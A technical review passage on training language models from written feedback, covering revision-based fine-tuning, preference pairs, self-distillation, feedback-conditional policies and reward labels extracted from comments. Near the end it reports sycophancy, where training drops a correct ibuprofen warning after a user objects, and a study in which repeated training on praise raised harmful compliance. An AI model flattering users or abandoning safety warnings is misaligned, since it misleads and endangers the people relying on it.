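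Revisions fail more often on harder tasks. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), models repeatedly tried to correct their answers using feedback from another model that had access to the right ones. Their accuracy levelled off below what feedback of that quality should have allowed, and most of the remaining errors came from failure to use the feedback rather than from faults in it. *Seq@K* (2026) describes revisions that change material the feedback never mentioned. Even revisions that met every point of the feedback often failed, because the model had broken something that was right before. A developer who only checks whether a revision meets the comment will miss such problems. For example, the ibuprofen revision might gain a correct warning but lose its plain style.

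Comments also seem to matter more when the prompt is difficult. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA used the edits in HelpSteer3 to train one model that revises answers using comments and another that revises without them. On AlpacaEval, a set of simple questions, answers revised without comments scored higher, 67.4 against 64.4. On Arena Hard, which has difficult prompts, answers scored 86.4 when revised with comments, 84.5 when revised without them, and 85.0 when left unrevised. The differences on Arena Hard are close to the margin of error, and a model trained on the reviewers' comments wrote the comments used in the test. The pattern is still plausible, because most models can improve answers to easy prompts on their own but need help finding the flaws in answers to hard ones.

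### Programs and chat answers

Programs offer a stricter test than summaries because a computer can check whether a revision works. Chen and colleagues used a 6.1-billion-parameter model, CodeGen-Mono, and a set of short Python exercises with automatic tests. They selected exercises that the model had failed in all 30 attempts. For each exercise, people commented on a failed program and wrote a corrected version. Each example cost $23 and took 27 minutes on average.

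The comments influenced the repairs. Before any fine-tuning, CodeGen-Mono solved 13.8% of these exercises within ten attempts when given the comment written for the program, and 4.0% when given a comment on a different program. Both rates were too low to be useful, so Chen and colleagues used 44 of the human corrections to train a separate revision model. It produced at least one working program for 78 of the remaining 128 exercises, and they fine-tuned the original model on one working program for each of those 78.

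| Fine-tuning data | Solved at first attempt | Solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| Reference solutions supplied with the exercises | 22% | 63% |
| Human corrections | 33% | 68% |
| Revisions made from human comments (ILF) | 36% | 68% |
| Revisions made from another model's comments | 19–25% | 55–59% |

The training sets covered the same exercises, except where the available programs depended on a model's own comments and repairs. The test had only 100 exercises, so the 3-point gap between ILF and human corrections is too small to rank them. ILF's 14-point lead over the reference solutions is more convincing. Chen and colleagues found that CodeGen-Mono assigned low probability to more of the reference solutions than of the repairs, and argue that a model learns more easily from a repaired version of its own program. The comparison with comments from another model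 is now mostly of historical interest, because that model was a version of GPT-3.5. It also wrote the repairs, so its weaker results don't isolate the value of a human comment.

The automatic tests replace the most doubtful assumption in the derivation, that a language model can judge whether a revision is good. Developers can instead exclude any program that fails the tests from the training set. No such test exists for an answer about ibuprofen. The filter also discards the comments on the 50 exercises without a working revision, and those were probably the hardest cases. The revision model succeeded less often as the number of bugs in the comment increased, so developers who collect comments with several criticisms may do better to have the model make one change at a time.

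NVIDIA has since trained chat models in a similar way on a much larger scale. Wang and colleagues took about 22,000 prompts, generated several drafts for each, used their comment-writing model to criticise the drafts, and revised them. They then used a reward model to pick the final answer and fine-tuned models to give that answer directly. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's score on Arena Hard rose from 18.3 to 55.5. Much of that rise must come from imitating a larger model, since the drafts came from Nemotron 70B, NVIDIA's own version of Llama. Nemotron's score rose from 85.0 to 88.4 when it was trained on the answers. But using a reward model to pick the best of 16 Nemotron drafts, without any revision, had already scored 88.5, so selection alone might account for Nemotron's gain.

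### Imitating a revision or preferring it

In the experiments so far, the policy learns only from the revision. The developer can also train on a preference pair, with the revision preferred over the original response. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, tested both methods on the same revisions.

The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B answer demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers. Annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked and gave reasons, such as factual errors, repetition or ignoring the instructions. They mostly ticked reasons in a list that the researchers had drawn up from an earlier round of written explanations, but they could also add a reason in their own words. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked passages per response and only 0.5 liked ones.

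Llama then revised each response from beginning to end, fixing one disliked passage at a time, so a response with three disliked passages led to a chain of four versions. CH-Wang and colleagues trained the model in several ways and had four people compare the results on 40 new prompts. They converted the 263 judgements into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, and had a language model judge a larger set.

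| Training | Examples or pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| SFT on the final revision | 277 | 1377 | 1353 |
| Preference for one unrevised response over another (A/B) | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Preference for the first edit over the original | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Preference for the final revision over the original | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Preference for each step over the one before, reduced sample | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
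| Preference for each step over the one before | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

Training the model to imitate the revisions had no measurable effect, but training it to prefer them to the original responses raised its rating by over 200 points. The model trained on the full set of stepwise pairs was rated 257 points higher than the SFT model, which means that people would choose its answer about 81% of the time. Training on stepwise pairs also worked better than training on ordinary A/B pairs, with an expected win rate of about 73%.

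This is probably because SFT raises the probability of the revision without marking the original as worse. The same model wrote both versions, so the faulty wording remains nearly as likely as before. A preference loss raises the revision's probability relative to the original's. If the two share an opening, its terms cancel in the loss, and training acts only on the text from the first change onwards. In an A/B pair, by contrast, the responses differ in many ways, and the better one usually has faults too.

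These results need caution because they come from 277 responses and one fairly small model, and 277 examples may be too few for SFT to have an effect. The 95% interval for the gap between A/B pairs and the full stepwise set runs from 4 to 247 points. The three best methods can't be distinguished from these data, so there is no good evidence that splitting a revision into steps helps. Every preference run on revisions also started from the SFT model. Although that model was no better than the original, this means preference learning was tested as an addition to SFT rather than a replacement for it. The reasons came mainly from ticked boxes, so the results may differ for free-text comments.

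Direct preference optimisation on revisions sometimes ruined the model when the two versions differed by a single edit, so CH-Wang and colleagues tried several related losses and chose one designed for very similar pairs. They also doubt that every revision step improves the response, since a half-revised text can be inconsistent in style.

In every run of the experiment, the policy learns from the revision, and only the training method changes. The results therefore support using the original response as a negative example. The experiment has no separate reward model, so it leaves open whether one would learn more from the same annotations.

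Annotating a pair of responses in full took 455 seconds, compared with 419 for a simple A/B choice. The relative increase was much larger in the Reddit experiment, where a comment took three times as long as a comparison, but the tasks explain much of the difference. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators had to read two long answers and a source document before choosing, and ticking a reason is quicker than writing one. Reviewers of short texts spend less time reading, so writing a comment adds proportionally more. For long answers, a developer who is already paying for comparisons can probably collect reasons at little extra cost.

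### When the revision copies the original

Developers can also use human edits to train the revision model. At NVIDIA, Wang and colleagues used the edits in HelpSteer3 to fine-tune Llama 3.3 70B to produce the edited response from the prompt, the original response and the comments. Unlike the human editors, the model returned about 30% of responses unchanged, even when the comments named clear faults.

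Wang and colleagues suspect the loss function is responsible. Editors leave most of a response unchanged, so most of the target tokens are copied from the input. A model that has learned only to copy already predicts most of the target correctly and has a low loss.

A model can learn about edits and still never make one. Suppose an edit could begin at any of ten sentences, and at each one the model gives a 90% probability to copying and 10% to a change. The probability of at least one change is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. But NVIDIA generated the revisions greedily, always choosing the model's most likely next token. At each of the ten points that token is the copied one, so the output is identical to the input. During training, the loss penalises the model for missing the change at only one token, because the editor's text is then part of its input and it can continue that text easily.

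NVIDIA fixed the problem with a reward model, using 3,274 responses that each had one edit that followed the comments and one that ignored them. NVIDIA trained it to score the first edit above both the second and an unchanged copy of the response. After reinforcement learning against this reward model, the revision model stopped returning unchanged copies, but its benchmark results barely moved. Arena Hard rose from 86.4 to 87.0, within the margin of error, and AlpacaEval fell from 64.4 to 62.8.

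Wadhwa and colleagues avoided the problem earlier in the process, by using a separate detector to find responses with factual errors and training the revision model only on those, so that an unchanged copy was never the right output. They also tried training revision models without a detector, on data in which half the responses were correct and had to be left unchanged. When they trained Llama 2 this way, a language-model judge gave the revision the same score as the original in at least 98% of cases.

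In ILF, an undetected copy becomes a training target and trains the policy to repeat the answer the reviewer criticised. *Seq@K* also reports exact copies among revised programs, more often from DeepSeek and Qwen models than from others. Developers can remove exact copies with a simple text comparison. Near copies, such as an ibuprofen answer with a new greeting and the same false "yes", are harder to catch, because developers have to check whether the revision fixed the fault.

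### What a revision keeps and loses

A good revision preserves the practical content of a comment. The corrected ibuprofen answer includes the warning and puts the pharmacist first, in the form a user would need. Fine-tuning on that answer doesn't require interpreting the comment or reducing it to a score that might hide a detail.

The policy will learn some things that did not come from the reviewer. She wrote that the combination was wrongly called safe, but she didn't name the risky drugs. The revision model has to name diuretics and ACE inhibitors from its own knowledge, and if it gets them wrong, the policy learns the error as if the reviewer had approved it. The policy also learns any other changes the revision model made. For medical answers, the reviewer should therefore see the revision before it enters the training set.

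Training on the revision alone discards the reviewer's reasons. The finished answer doesn't show which sentences she objected to, which she praised and which nobody considered. The plain style survives only if the revision model keeps it, and nothing marks it as a strength. Nor does anything indicate that the false reassurance was dangerous and the position of the pharmacist a smaller matter. Pairing the revision with the original shows what changed, but not why or how much each change mattered. This could limit how well the policy generalises to naproxen, since it can memorise the new ibuprofen answer without learning the underlying rule about anti-inflammatories.

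Scheurer and colleagues also tried keeping the comment in the training target. They trained GPT-3 to read a draft summary, write a comment on it and then write the revision. Its win rate against human summaries was 26.1%, ten percentage points below that of a model trained on the revisions alone. They attribute the drop to the difficulty of writing both the comment and the revision, and think that a better model, more data or different settings might reverse it.

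## Training the policy on the comment itself

Having GPT-3 write the comment before the revision made its summaries worse. However, since 2025 researchers have used comments in training in other ways, without selecting revisions or training a reward model on comments. They have placed the comment before the response as a description of it, used the comment to make the model its own teacher, and trained the policy to predict the comment.

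### Asking for an answer that would earn praise

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, reverse the usual order of response and comment. The policy reads the prompt and the comment, then learns to produce the response that the comment describes:

loss = −log π(y | x, c)

Here c is the comment. In the training data, the faulty ibuprofen answer would follow the comment that it is clear but wrongly calls the combination safe, and a good answer would follow a comment such as "accurate and clear". After training, the developer puts a favourable comment in front of every new question, and the policy generates the kind of answer that usually followed such comments in training. Luo and colleagues call this a feedback-conditional policy.

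Training the policy on the comment makes negative comments usable. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the faulty answer would make the false "yes" more likely whenever someone asks about ibuprofen. Including the comment makes that answer more likely mainly after a comment that describes the fault. Mixed comments help too. A policy that has seen "clear but wrong" and "accurate but muddled" may be able to produce an answer that is both accurate and clear, even if it rarely saw one in training. Luo and colleagues compare this to image generators that can draw a banana surfing on the ocean by combining what they learned from ordinary captions.

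If the training succeeds fully, the policy follows Bayes' rule:

π(y | x, c) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · p(c | x, y)

The last term is the probability that the reviewer would write comment c about response y. Suppose the original model gives the right warning in 20% of its answers, and a pharmacist would write "accurate and clear" about 80% of those answers and 5% of the others. Conditioning on that comment raises the share of answers with the right warning to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04), or 80%.

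The experiments used comments that GPT-5-nano wrote on answers to maths and general reasoning questions. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, it scored 68.5% when given a comment that praised accurate, clear reasoning and 17.1% when given one that called the answer incoherent. Before this training, it had scored 63.8%. The policy had therefore learned to use the comment, and training on bad answers had not made its answers worse when the comment was positive.

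The first stage of training raised the average score on five maths benchmarks from 27.0% to 28.8%, less than the 30.4% reached by fine-tuning on correct answers alone. In a second, online stage, the policy answered new questions when prompted with a favourable comment such as "accurate and clear". GPT-5-nano then commented on the answers, and the policy trained on each answer together with its new comment, so a wrong answer was paired with criticism. This stage raised the average to 38.7%, about level with the 38.4% that GRPO reached using GPT-5-nano's numerical scores.

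The method still used some scores. Luo and colleagues used them to pick the favourable comments, and they chose one correct and one incorrect answer per problem for the first stage. The online stage would also be expensive with human reviewers. Each batch needed 8,192 new comments, so thirty batches would take about as many as HelpSteer3 contains. But cheaper comments may be good enough. In a comparison that used smaller batches, average accuracy fell only from 35.3% to 32.8% when GPT-5-nano imitated users' casual remarks instead of a professional reviewer's comments.

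### The same model as teacher and student

Self-distillation uses the comment as advice. If a developer gives a capable model the ibuprofen question together with the reviewer's comment, the model will probably include the warning in its answer. The model with the comment is the teacher, and the same model without it is the student. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's. Given a comment about a false reassurance, a self-distillation teacher should avoid giving one, whereas a feedback-conditional policy should produce one.

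Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, developed a version called self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO). The student writes an answer. The teacher writes nothing new, but computes how likely each possible next token would be at every point in the student's answer, given the comment. The loss adds up the differences:

loss = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, c, y₍<t₎) )

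Here y₍<t₎ stands for the tokens before position t. The training holds the teacher's side fixed during each update, so that the student moves towards the teacher and the teacher doesn't learn to ignore the comment. In the language of reinforcement learning, each token has its own advantage:

Aₜ = log [ π(yₜ | x, c, y₍<t₎) / π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) ]

The table applies this to the ibuprofen answer with invented probabilities.

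| Place in the answer | Token | Probability without the comment | Probability with the comment | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | "Yes" | 0.70 | 0.10 | −1.95 |
| First word | "Not" (an alternative the student didn't write) | 0.05 | 0.40 | +2.08 |
| First sentence | "safe" | 0.60 | 0.15 | −1.39 |
| A plainly worded explanation | "take" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Last line | "pharmacist" | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.41 |

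Training makes "Yes" and "safe" less likely without changing the probability of the plain wording, as the reviewer wanted. GRPO would have given every token in the answer the same negative advantage. Training can also make "Not" more likely, because the loss compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens. A version that takes less compute adjusts only the probabilities of the tokens that the student wrote.

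The last row shows a weakness. The reviewer wanted the pharmacist mentioned first, but the student's answer doesn't mention the pharmacist until the last line. At that point the teacher is continuing an answer that still lacks the mention, so it may assign it an even higher probability than the student did. Only the predictions near the start of the answer can teach the student to move the mention there.

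Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests, plus a correct program whenever the model had found one itself. SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO raised it to 41.2%. When the researchers averaged the token advantages into one score per answer, accuracy fell but stayed above GRPO's, so the richer feedback and the token-level credit both contributed.

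The correct programs mattered at least as much as the text. In shorter runs, training on error messages alone reached 39.9%, training on the model's own correct programs reached 42.6%, and combining them reached 48.3%. A reviewer's comment rarely includes a full solution, so training on it may be closer to training on error messages alone. A model can still learn from error messages when it has no solution to learn from. On nine problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the untrained model.

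The method needs a model that can make good use of feedback. With the small Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO. The teacher also has to change more slowly than the student. When it changed as fast as the student, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down, while a teacher frozen at the start reached 48.8%.

### Learning from users' follow-up messages

Only one of the main experiments with these methods trained on text from people. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) applied SDPO to the messages users wrote after reading a response. They used WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat that other researchers had selected for signs of dissatisfaction, corrections and requests for revision. About 14,000 of its conversations included a follow-up, which gave about 50,000 examples, each containing the conversation so far,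 a response and the user's next message.

The teacher's prompt described the follow-up as a future user message and told the model to use it as guidance. The rest of the method was as described above, with one compromise: GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the responses, so the models in training learned from mistakes they hadn't made.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
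|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B (SFT version) | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B (DPO version) | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

IFEval checks whether a response follows precise instructions, for example about format, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge. Qwen3-8B improved on every benchmark. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on the hard prompts, which cover maths and programming. The Olmo models mostly gained less than a point, and gains that small could be due to chance. Language models judged the responses for AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, so these results don't show whether people would prefer the new responses.

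Filtering helped, but the method also worked to some extent without it. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 random WildChat conversations, its AlpacaEval score rose to 50.7, compared with 51.9 with filtering. Its score on the hard prompts fell slightly, from 14.0 to 13.4.

The token advantages may explain why random conversations did so little harm. In one example, the model had drafted an email to a teammate and the user replied by asking for 27 times 4. The teacher's predictions for the email hardly changed, so the model had almost nothing to learn from the reply. When another user asked for a more formal version of a draft, informal words such as "Hey", "Quick" and "Just" received large negative advantages. Both examples come from a set of 24 that the researchers chose as illustrations, so they don't show how often the teacher interprets a message correctly.

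A relevant follow-up can also mislead. The person who asked for a formal email may have been happy with the first draft and wanted a second version for someone else. As with the vegan pasta recipe, training on the request would still make the model more formal the next time anybody needs a work email. Kleine Buening and colleagues didn't use WildBench, where the scores of Liu and colleagues' models fell, so it is unclear whether self-distillation avoids that drop.

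The SDPO paper compares its method with supervised fine-tuning on the logged responses, which lowered Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. This rules out imitation of those responses as the source of SDPO's gains. It doesn't show that self-distillation uses comments better than fine-tuning does, because the fine-tuned model never saw the follow-ups and was imitating answers from models that were sometimes weaker than itself. A fairer test would be to revise each response according to the follow-up and fine-tune on the revisions.

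Self-distillation may be better suited to adapting a model to one person, since one user's wishes then can't affect what other users receive. Kleine Buening and colleagues tried this with simulated users. Qwen3-4B wrote summaries for a user who liked concise, casual, beginner-friendly text. Its summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% of the time after 200. When the researchers reversed a user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its style. A real person is likely to be less consistent than Qwen3-8B, which both played the user and judged the summaries.

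### Predicting the comment

In feedback modelling, the policy reads a prompt and a response and learns to predict the comment. Song and colleagues add this task to ordinary reinforcement learning:

objective = average reward − λ · average of [ −log π(c | x, y) ]

The weight λ sets how much the prediction task counts. Only the comment's tokens enter the second term, so that term doesn't directly make any response more or less likely. It can still improve the responses, because the model uses the same parameters to predict comments and to write responses. To predict that a pharmacist will object to the word "safe", the model has to represent which drugs are risky together, and it can then use that knowledge when it answers.

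Predicting comments, like using them in other ways, is most useful when good answers are rare. In a simplified mathematical model, Song and colleagues show that if a fraction ε of attempts succeed, estimating even one component of the update reliably from reward alone takes on the order of 1/ε attempts.

They compared feedback modelling with their own form of self-distillation, which trains the student on the teacher's second attempts. They weighted each second attempt by its score minus the average score of the first attempts, so training makes attempts below that average less likely. Qwen3-235B wrote the feedback, and Llama 3.1 8B was the model they trained.

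| Task | Before training | GRPO | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| MATH500 (after training on the DAPO problems) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories, scored out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (varied writing, scored out of 10) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Both methods beat GRPO on every task here, by a wide margin on the puzzles. Some of the gain may come from the feedback model, which is almost thirty times the size of the learner and can include hints about the solution in its feedback. But the content of the feedback also mattered, since self-distillation did worse when the researchers replaced the feedback with a sentence indicating only whether the answer was correct.

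Predicting comments can't replace training on answers. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B only on GPT-5-nano's brief comments, and its average maths score fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. They note that this kind of training can work well with detailed critiques. Song and colleagues' policy was also learning to answer through reinforcement learning, which probably protected it from a similar drop.

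After training, feedback modelling also lets the policy criticise its own answer and try again without a reviewer. In Song and colleagues' tests, this raised accuracy for a few rounds, after which accuracy levelled off.

### When the teacher misses the point

Self-distillation gives every token an advantage, whether or not the teacher has identified the error. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, tested whether the advantages fall in the right places. They located the errors in wrong solutions to logic and maths problems and measured how much the teacher's predictions shifted just after an error, relative to error-free parts of the same solution. As a control, they gave the teacher text about a different problem and subtracted the shift it caused.

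A teacher given the correct solution barely reacted to the errors. With Qwen3-1.7B on one set of maths problems, the shift was 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.99 when the teacher was given a written critique from GPT-5.2. The information was the same in both cases, because GPT-5.2 wrote its critique from that same solution. Maniparambil and colleagues argue that finding an error requires a search, which a model doesn't perform when it only scores existing text. Their critiques quoted a faulty sentence and explained what was wrong with it. The quotation mainly affected where the teacher reacted, and the explanation affected how its predictions changed.

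*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation in mathematics, describes a related experiment by Kara and Ersoy. A critique that rewrote only the wrong steps led to accuracy 5.3 points higher than a full reference solution did. The reference solution altered the teacher's predictions everywhere, including at steps that were already right.

Models wrote the critiques in both experiments, but the results suggest asking human reviewers to say where an error is and why it is wrong. "The first sentence calls the combination safe, but some blood pressure drugs make ibuprofen dangerous for the kidneys" does both, so it is more useful to the teacher than "This is wrong." *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) makes a similar point about automatic feedback, which often reports a failure without identifying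 the decision that caused it. The teacher then has to work out the cause before it can help the student.

A teacher can also make little use of what it is shown. In maths experiments with a small Qwen model, *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) traces much of the training signal to the wording of the teacher's prompt rather than to the worked solution inside it. Developers can check for this with the control that Maniparambil and colleagues used, which swaps in a comment on some other answer. If that comment shifts the predictions just as much, the model isn't learning from what the reviewer said.

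Even an attentive teacher has little effect by scoring the student's answers if none of them comes near the right one. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) grouped maths problems by how often the student solved them at the start. On problems the student solved more than 60% of the time, scoring its own answers worked better than training on answers the teacher had written. On problems it had failed in all 128 attempts, scoring barely helped, and the teacher's answers helped a lot. If a policy opens every ibuprofen answer with "Yes", most of the teacher's scoring concerns how to continue from that bad start.

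Training on the teacher's answers also has drawbacks. In Hübotter and colleagues' programming tests, it reached only 42.7%, against 48.8% for SDPO, and the model lost more of its other abilities. Hao and colleagues propose a compromise in which the teacher starts from the student's own text and rewrites only the faulty passage, and the student trains on that rewrite. This beat the strongest alternative by 5.65% on maths. The feedback came from reference solutions, so the method still needs to be tested on human comments.

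### Wrong comments and praise

Suppose the policy correctly warns a user about ibuprofen, and the user replies that the drug is harmless and the model should stop scaring people. *Pigeonholing* (2026) describes sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users at the expense of the facts, as well documented. A teacher that agrees with the user will assign the warning a lower probability, and the student will learn to omit it for everyone. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't by itself distinguish honest follow-ups from attempts to manipulate the model. They suggest adding principles for interpreting feedback to the teacher's prompt but did not test this.

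A feedback-conditional policy takes on its reviewers' mistakes in another way. Suppose the reviewers in the earlier example are people who don't know about the interaction, rather than a pharmacist. They praise 60% of the false reassurances, because these are short and comforting, and 50% of the correct warnings. Asking the policy for praised answers then lowers the share of correct warnings from 20% to about 17%, because the policy has learned that these reviewers like a flattering or reassuring style.

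Luo and colleagues observed a feedback loop of this kind with answer length, though they didn't measure flattery. When the favourable comments included praise for being concise, the policy's answers kept getting shorter during the online stage and training became unstable. Short answers earned more praise for being short, which led to still shorter ones. Removing comments about length solved the problem. Comments that reward flattery would be harder to filter out, because a reviewer charmed by an answer will usually call it helpful or clear.

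Training on praise made a model less safe in experiments by Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), reported in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*. They repeatedly trained Qwen3 14B on 20 harmful requests that it initially handled safely. Simulated users, played by another model, praised its refusals, but the share of harmful requests it complied with on a separate safety test still rose from 31% to as much as 64%. The simulated users were told to accept refusals and not to pressure the model, so reading their comments would not have revealed the danger. A developer who trains in repeated rounds should therefore test the model's safety between them.

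Self-distillation can also make a model's answers less varied. Robert and Qader cite an experiment with Qwen3-8B in which average accuracy on single attempts rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, while the chance of at least one success in sixteen attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. The teacher saw a correct solution, and they suggest that feedback about errors is less risky because it doesn't reveal the whole answer.

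### Where the supervised and reward routes overlap

These methods belong to the supervised route because the policy learns from text or predictions, without a separate model that learns to score responses. Mathematically, however, they come close to the reward route. A perfectly trained feedback-conditional policy also maximises the KL-penalised objective from the first section, with β = 1 and the reward set to log p(c | x, y), the log probability that a reviewer would write the favourable comment. It can therefore go wrong for the same reason as a policy trained by reinforcement learning if the comments are a poor guide to quality.

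Self-distillation also contains an implicit reward. The advantage it uses in training is the log of a ratio between two versions of the policy, which is the same form as the reward in DPO. DPO's reward comes from a policy trained on many preferences, whereas self-distillation's comes from a single comment in the prompt. Because SDPO produces ordinary advantages, developers can mix it with GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues found that a mixture worked much better than SDPO alone for the weak Qwen3-0.6B and slightly worse for stronger models.

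Kleine Buening and colleagues go further and argue that their method implicitly maximises the user's unstated reward r(x, y). Under idealised assumptions, they show that the advantage of a whole response, averaged over the messages a user might send, equals

r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

This result is weaker than the one behind DPO, where Z depends only on the prompt and cancels out. Here Z also depends on the response, so a higher advantage need not mean a higher reward. The derivation also assumes that the teacher follows Bayes' rule. Under that rule, a complaint would make a faulty answer more likely, because faulty answers are the ones that attract complaints. A feedback-conditional policy is designed to behave this way. The self-distillation teacher instead makes a faulty answer less likely after a complaint, because it is prompted to use the message as guidance.

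Unlike training with a reward model, self-distillation needs a comment for every response the policy trains on, which is the main practical difference for developers. Feedback modelling falls between the two, because a policy that has learned to predict comments can write them for new responses. If a developer turned those comments into scores, the policy would act as its own generative reward model.

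## Turning comments into labels for a reward model

Reinforcement learning requires a numerical reward, but a policy that predicts comments outputs text. To get a numerical reward, developers can convert reviewers' comments into labels and train a reward model to predict those labels for new responses.

The crudest method reduces the comment to a single score. In HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's collection of comments, a program can get the score from the fixed opening phrase and ignore the rest. The comment on the ibuprofen answer might become a 3 out of 5, which doesn't record the false reassurance. A more detailed method labels parts of the response, so that the sentence calling the combination safe gets a negative label and the plain explanation gets a positive one. Developers can also turn the comment into answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response is accurate and whether it is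 clear.

In *RLBFF* (reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback), Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied the yes-or-no approach to the HelpSteer3 comments.

### Extracting principles from comments

NVIDIA's researchers call each yes-or-no criterion, such as "clarity" or "accuracy of information", a principle. They asked DeepSeek V3, a large open language model, to list the principles that the reviewer had applied in each comment, rather than working from a fixed list. For each principle, the model had to quote the supporting words from the comment and then state whether, according to those words, the response satisfied the principle (yes, no or partially).

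The quotation is there because, in early spot checks without it, the model frequently listed principles that the reviewer had never mentioned. The prompt contains the comment but not the response, so the model converts the reviewer's opinion without checking it, and if the reviewer is wrong about ibuprofen, the label will be wrong too.

DeepSeek V3 produced about 1.2 million principles, or roughly five per comment. NVIDIA then applied four filters.

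| What the filter removes | Amount removed |
|---|---|
| Principles whose quotation doesn't resemble any part of the comment | 2.2% |
| "Helpfulness", which came from the fixed opening phrase | 4.5% |
| Principles with the answer "partially" | 13.8% |
| Principles that the response's other reviewers didn't also raise | About nine in ten of those left |

Wang and colleagues dropped the "partially" answers because ordinary language doesn't show whether a reviewer means 10% or 90%. Of the remaining answers, 64.6% were yes and 35.4% were no.

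The last filter has to match principles that are worded differently but mean much the same, such as "correctness" and "accuracy". NVIDIA used an embedding model, which converts each phrase into a list of numbers so that phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. It kept a principle only if every other reviewer of the response had raised one with a similarity above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. This left about 100,000 principles, or about 33,000 distinct labels, because three reviewers had each contributed their own version of the same point. The labels use 1,414 different names, more than half of them a single word, and the most common words are clarity, accuracy and relevance.

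The researchers report an average of 1.27 surviving principles per comment. But 100,000 principles spread over all 245,000 comments would be only 0.4 each, so the average must leave out comments with no surviving principles. If so, about two-thirds of the comments contributed nothing to the training data. The team chose a strict filter because they preferred losing correct principles to training on mistaken ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 gave 95,000 labels and raising it to 0.9 gave 11,000, and both changes produced worse reward models.

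Three volunteers then checked 126 of the extracted principles against the comments they came from. A majority agreed with the principle and its answer in 88.9% of cases. The volunteers agreed only moderately with one another: Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to three or more judges, was 0.447. The check covered only what the model extracted, so it doesn't measure how many of the reviewers' points the model missed.

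### The ibuprofen comment as labels

The method would treat the ibuprofen comment roughly as follows.

| Words in the comment | Principle and answer | What both other reviewers must mention |
|---|---|---|
| "clear" | Clarity: yes | Clarity or readability |
| "wrongly calls the combination safe" | Accuracy of information: no | Accuracy or correctness |
| "buries the advice about the pharmacist" | Prominence of safety advice: no | The position of the advice |

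The label for clarity will probably be kept, because reviewers often mention clarity. The label about the pharmacist will probably be dropped, because two other people are unlikely to raise the same point.

Whether the filter keeps the accuracy label depends on what the other two reviewers know. If neither mentions accuracy, the filter removes the label, and the answer enters the training data only as an example of clear writing. If both call the answer accurate, the outcome may be worse, because the filter, as Wang and colleagues describe it, compares the names of principles and not the "yes" or "no" given for each. One "no" and two "yes" labels for accuracy could therefore all pass.

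Even if all three labels are kept, "accuracy of information: no" doesn't show which sentence was false, which drugs are risky to combine, or what the model should have written. A wrong date in a history answer would get the same label as advice that could damage someone's kidneys.

The loss of degree matters when developers combine several labels into one reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula:

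r(x, y) = Σ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y)

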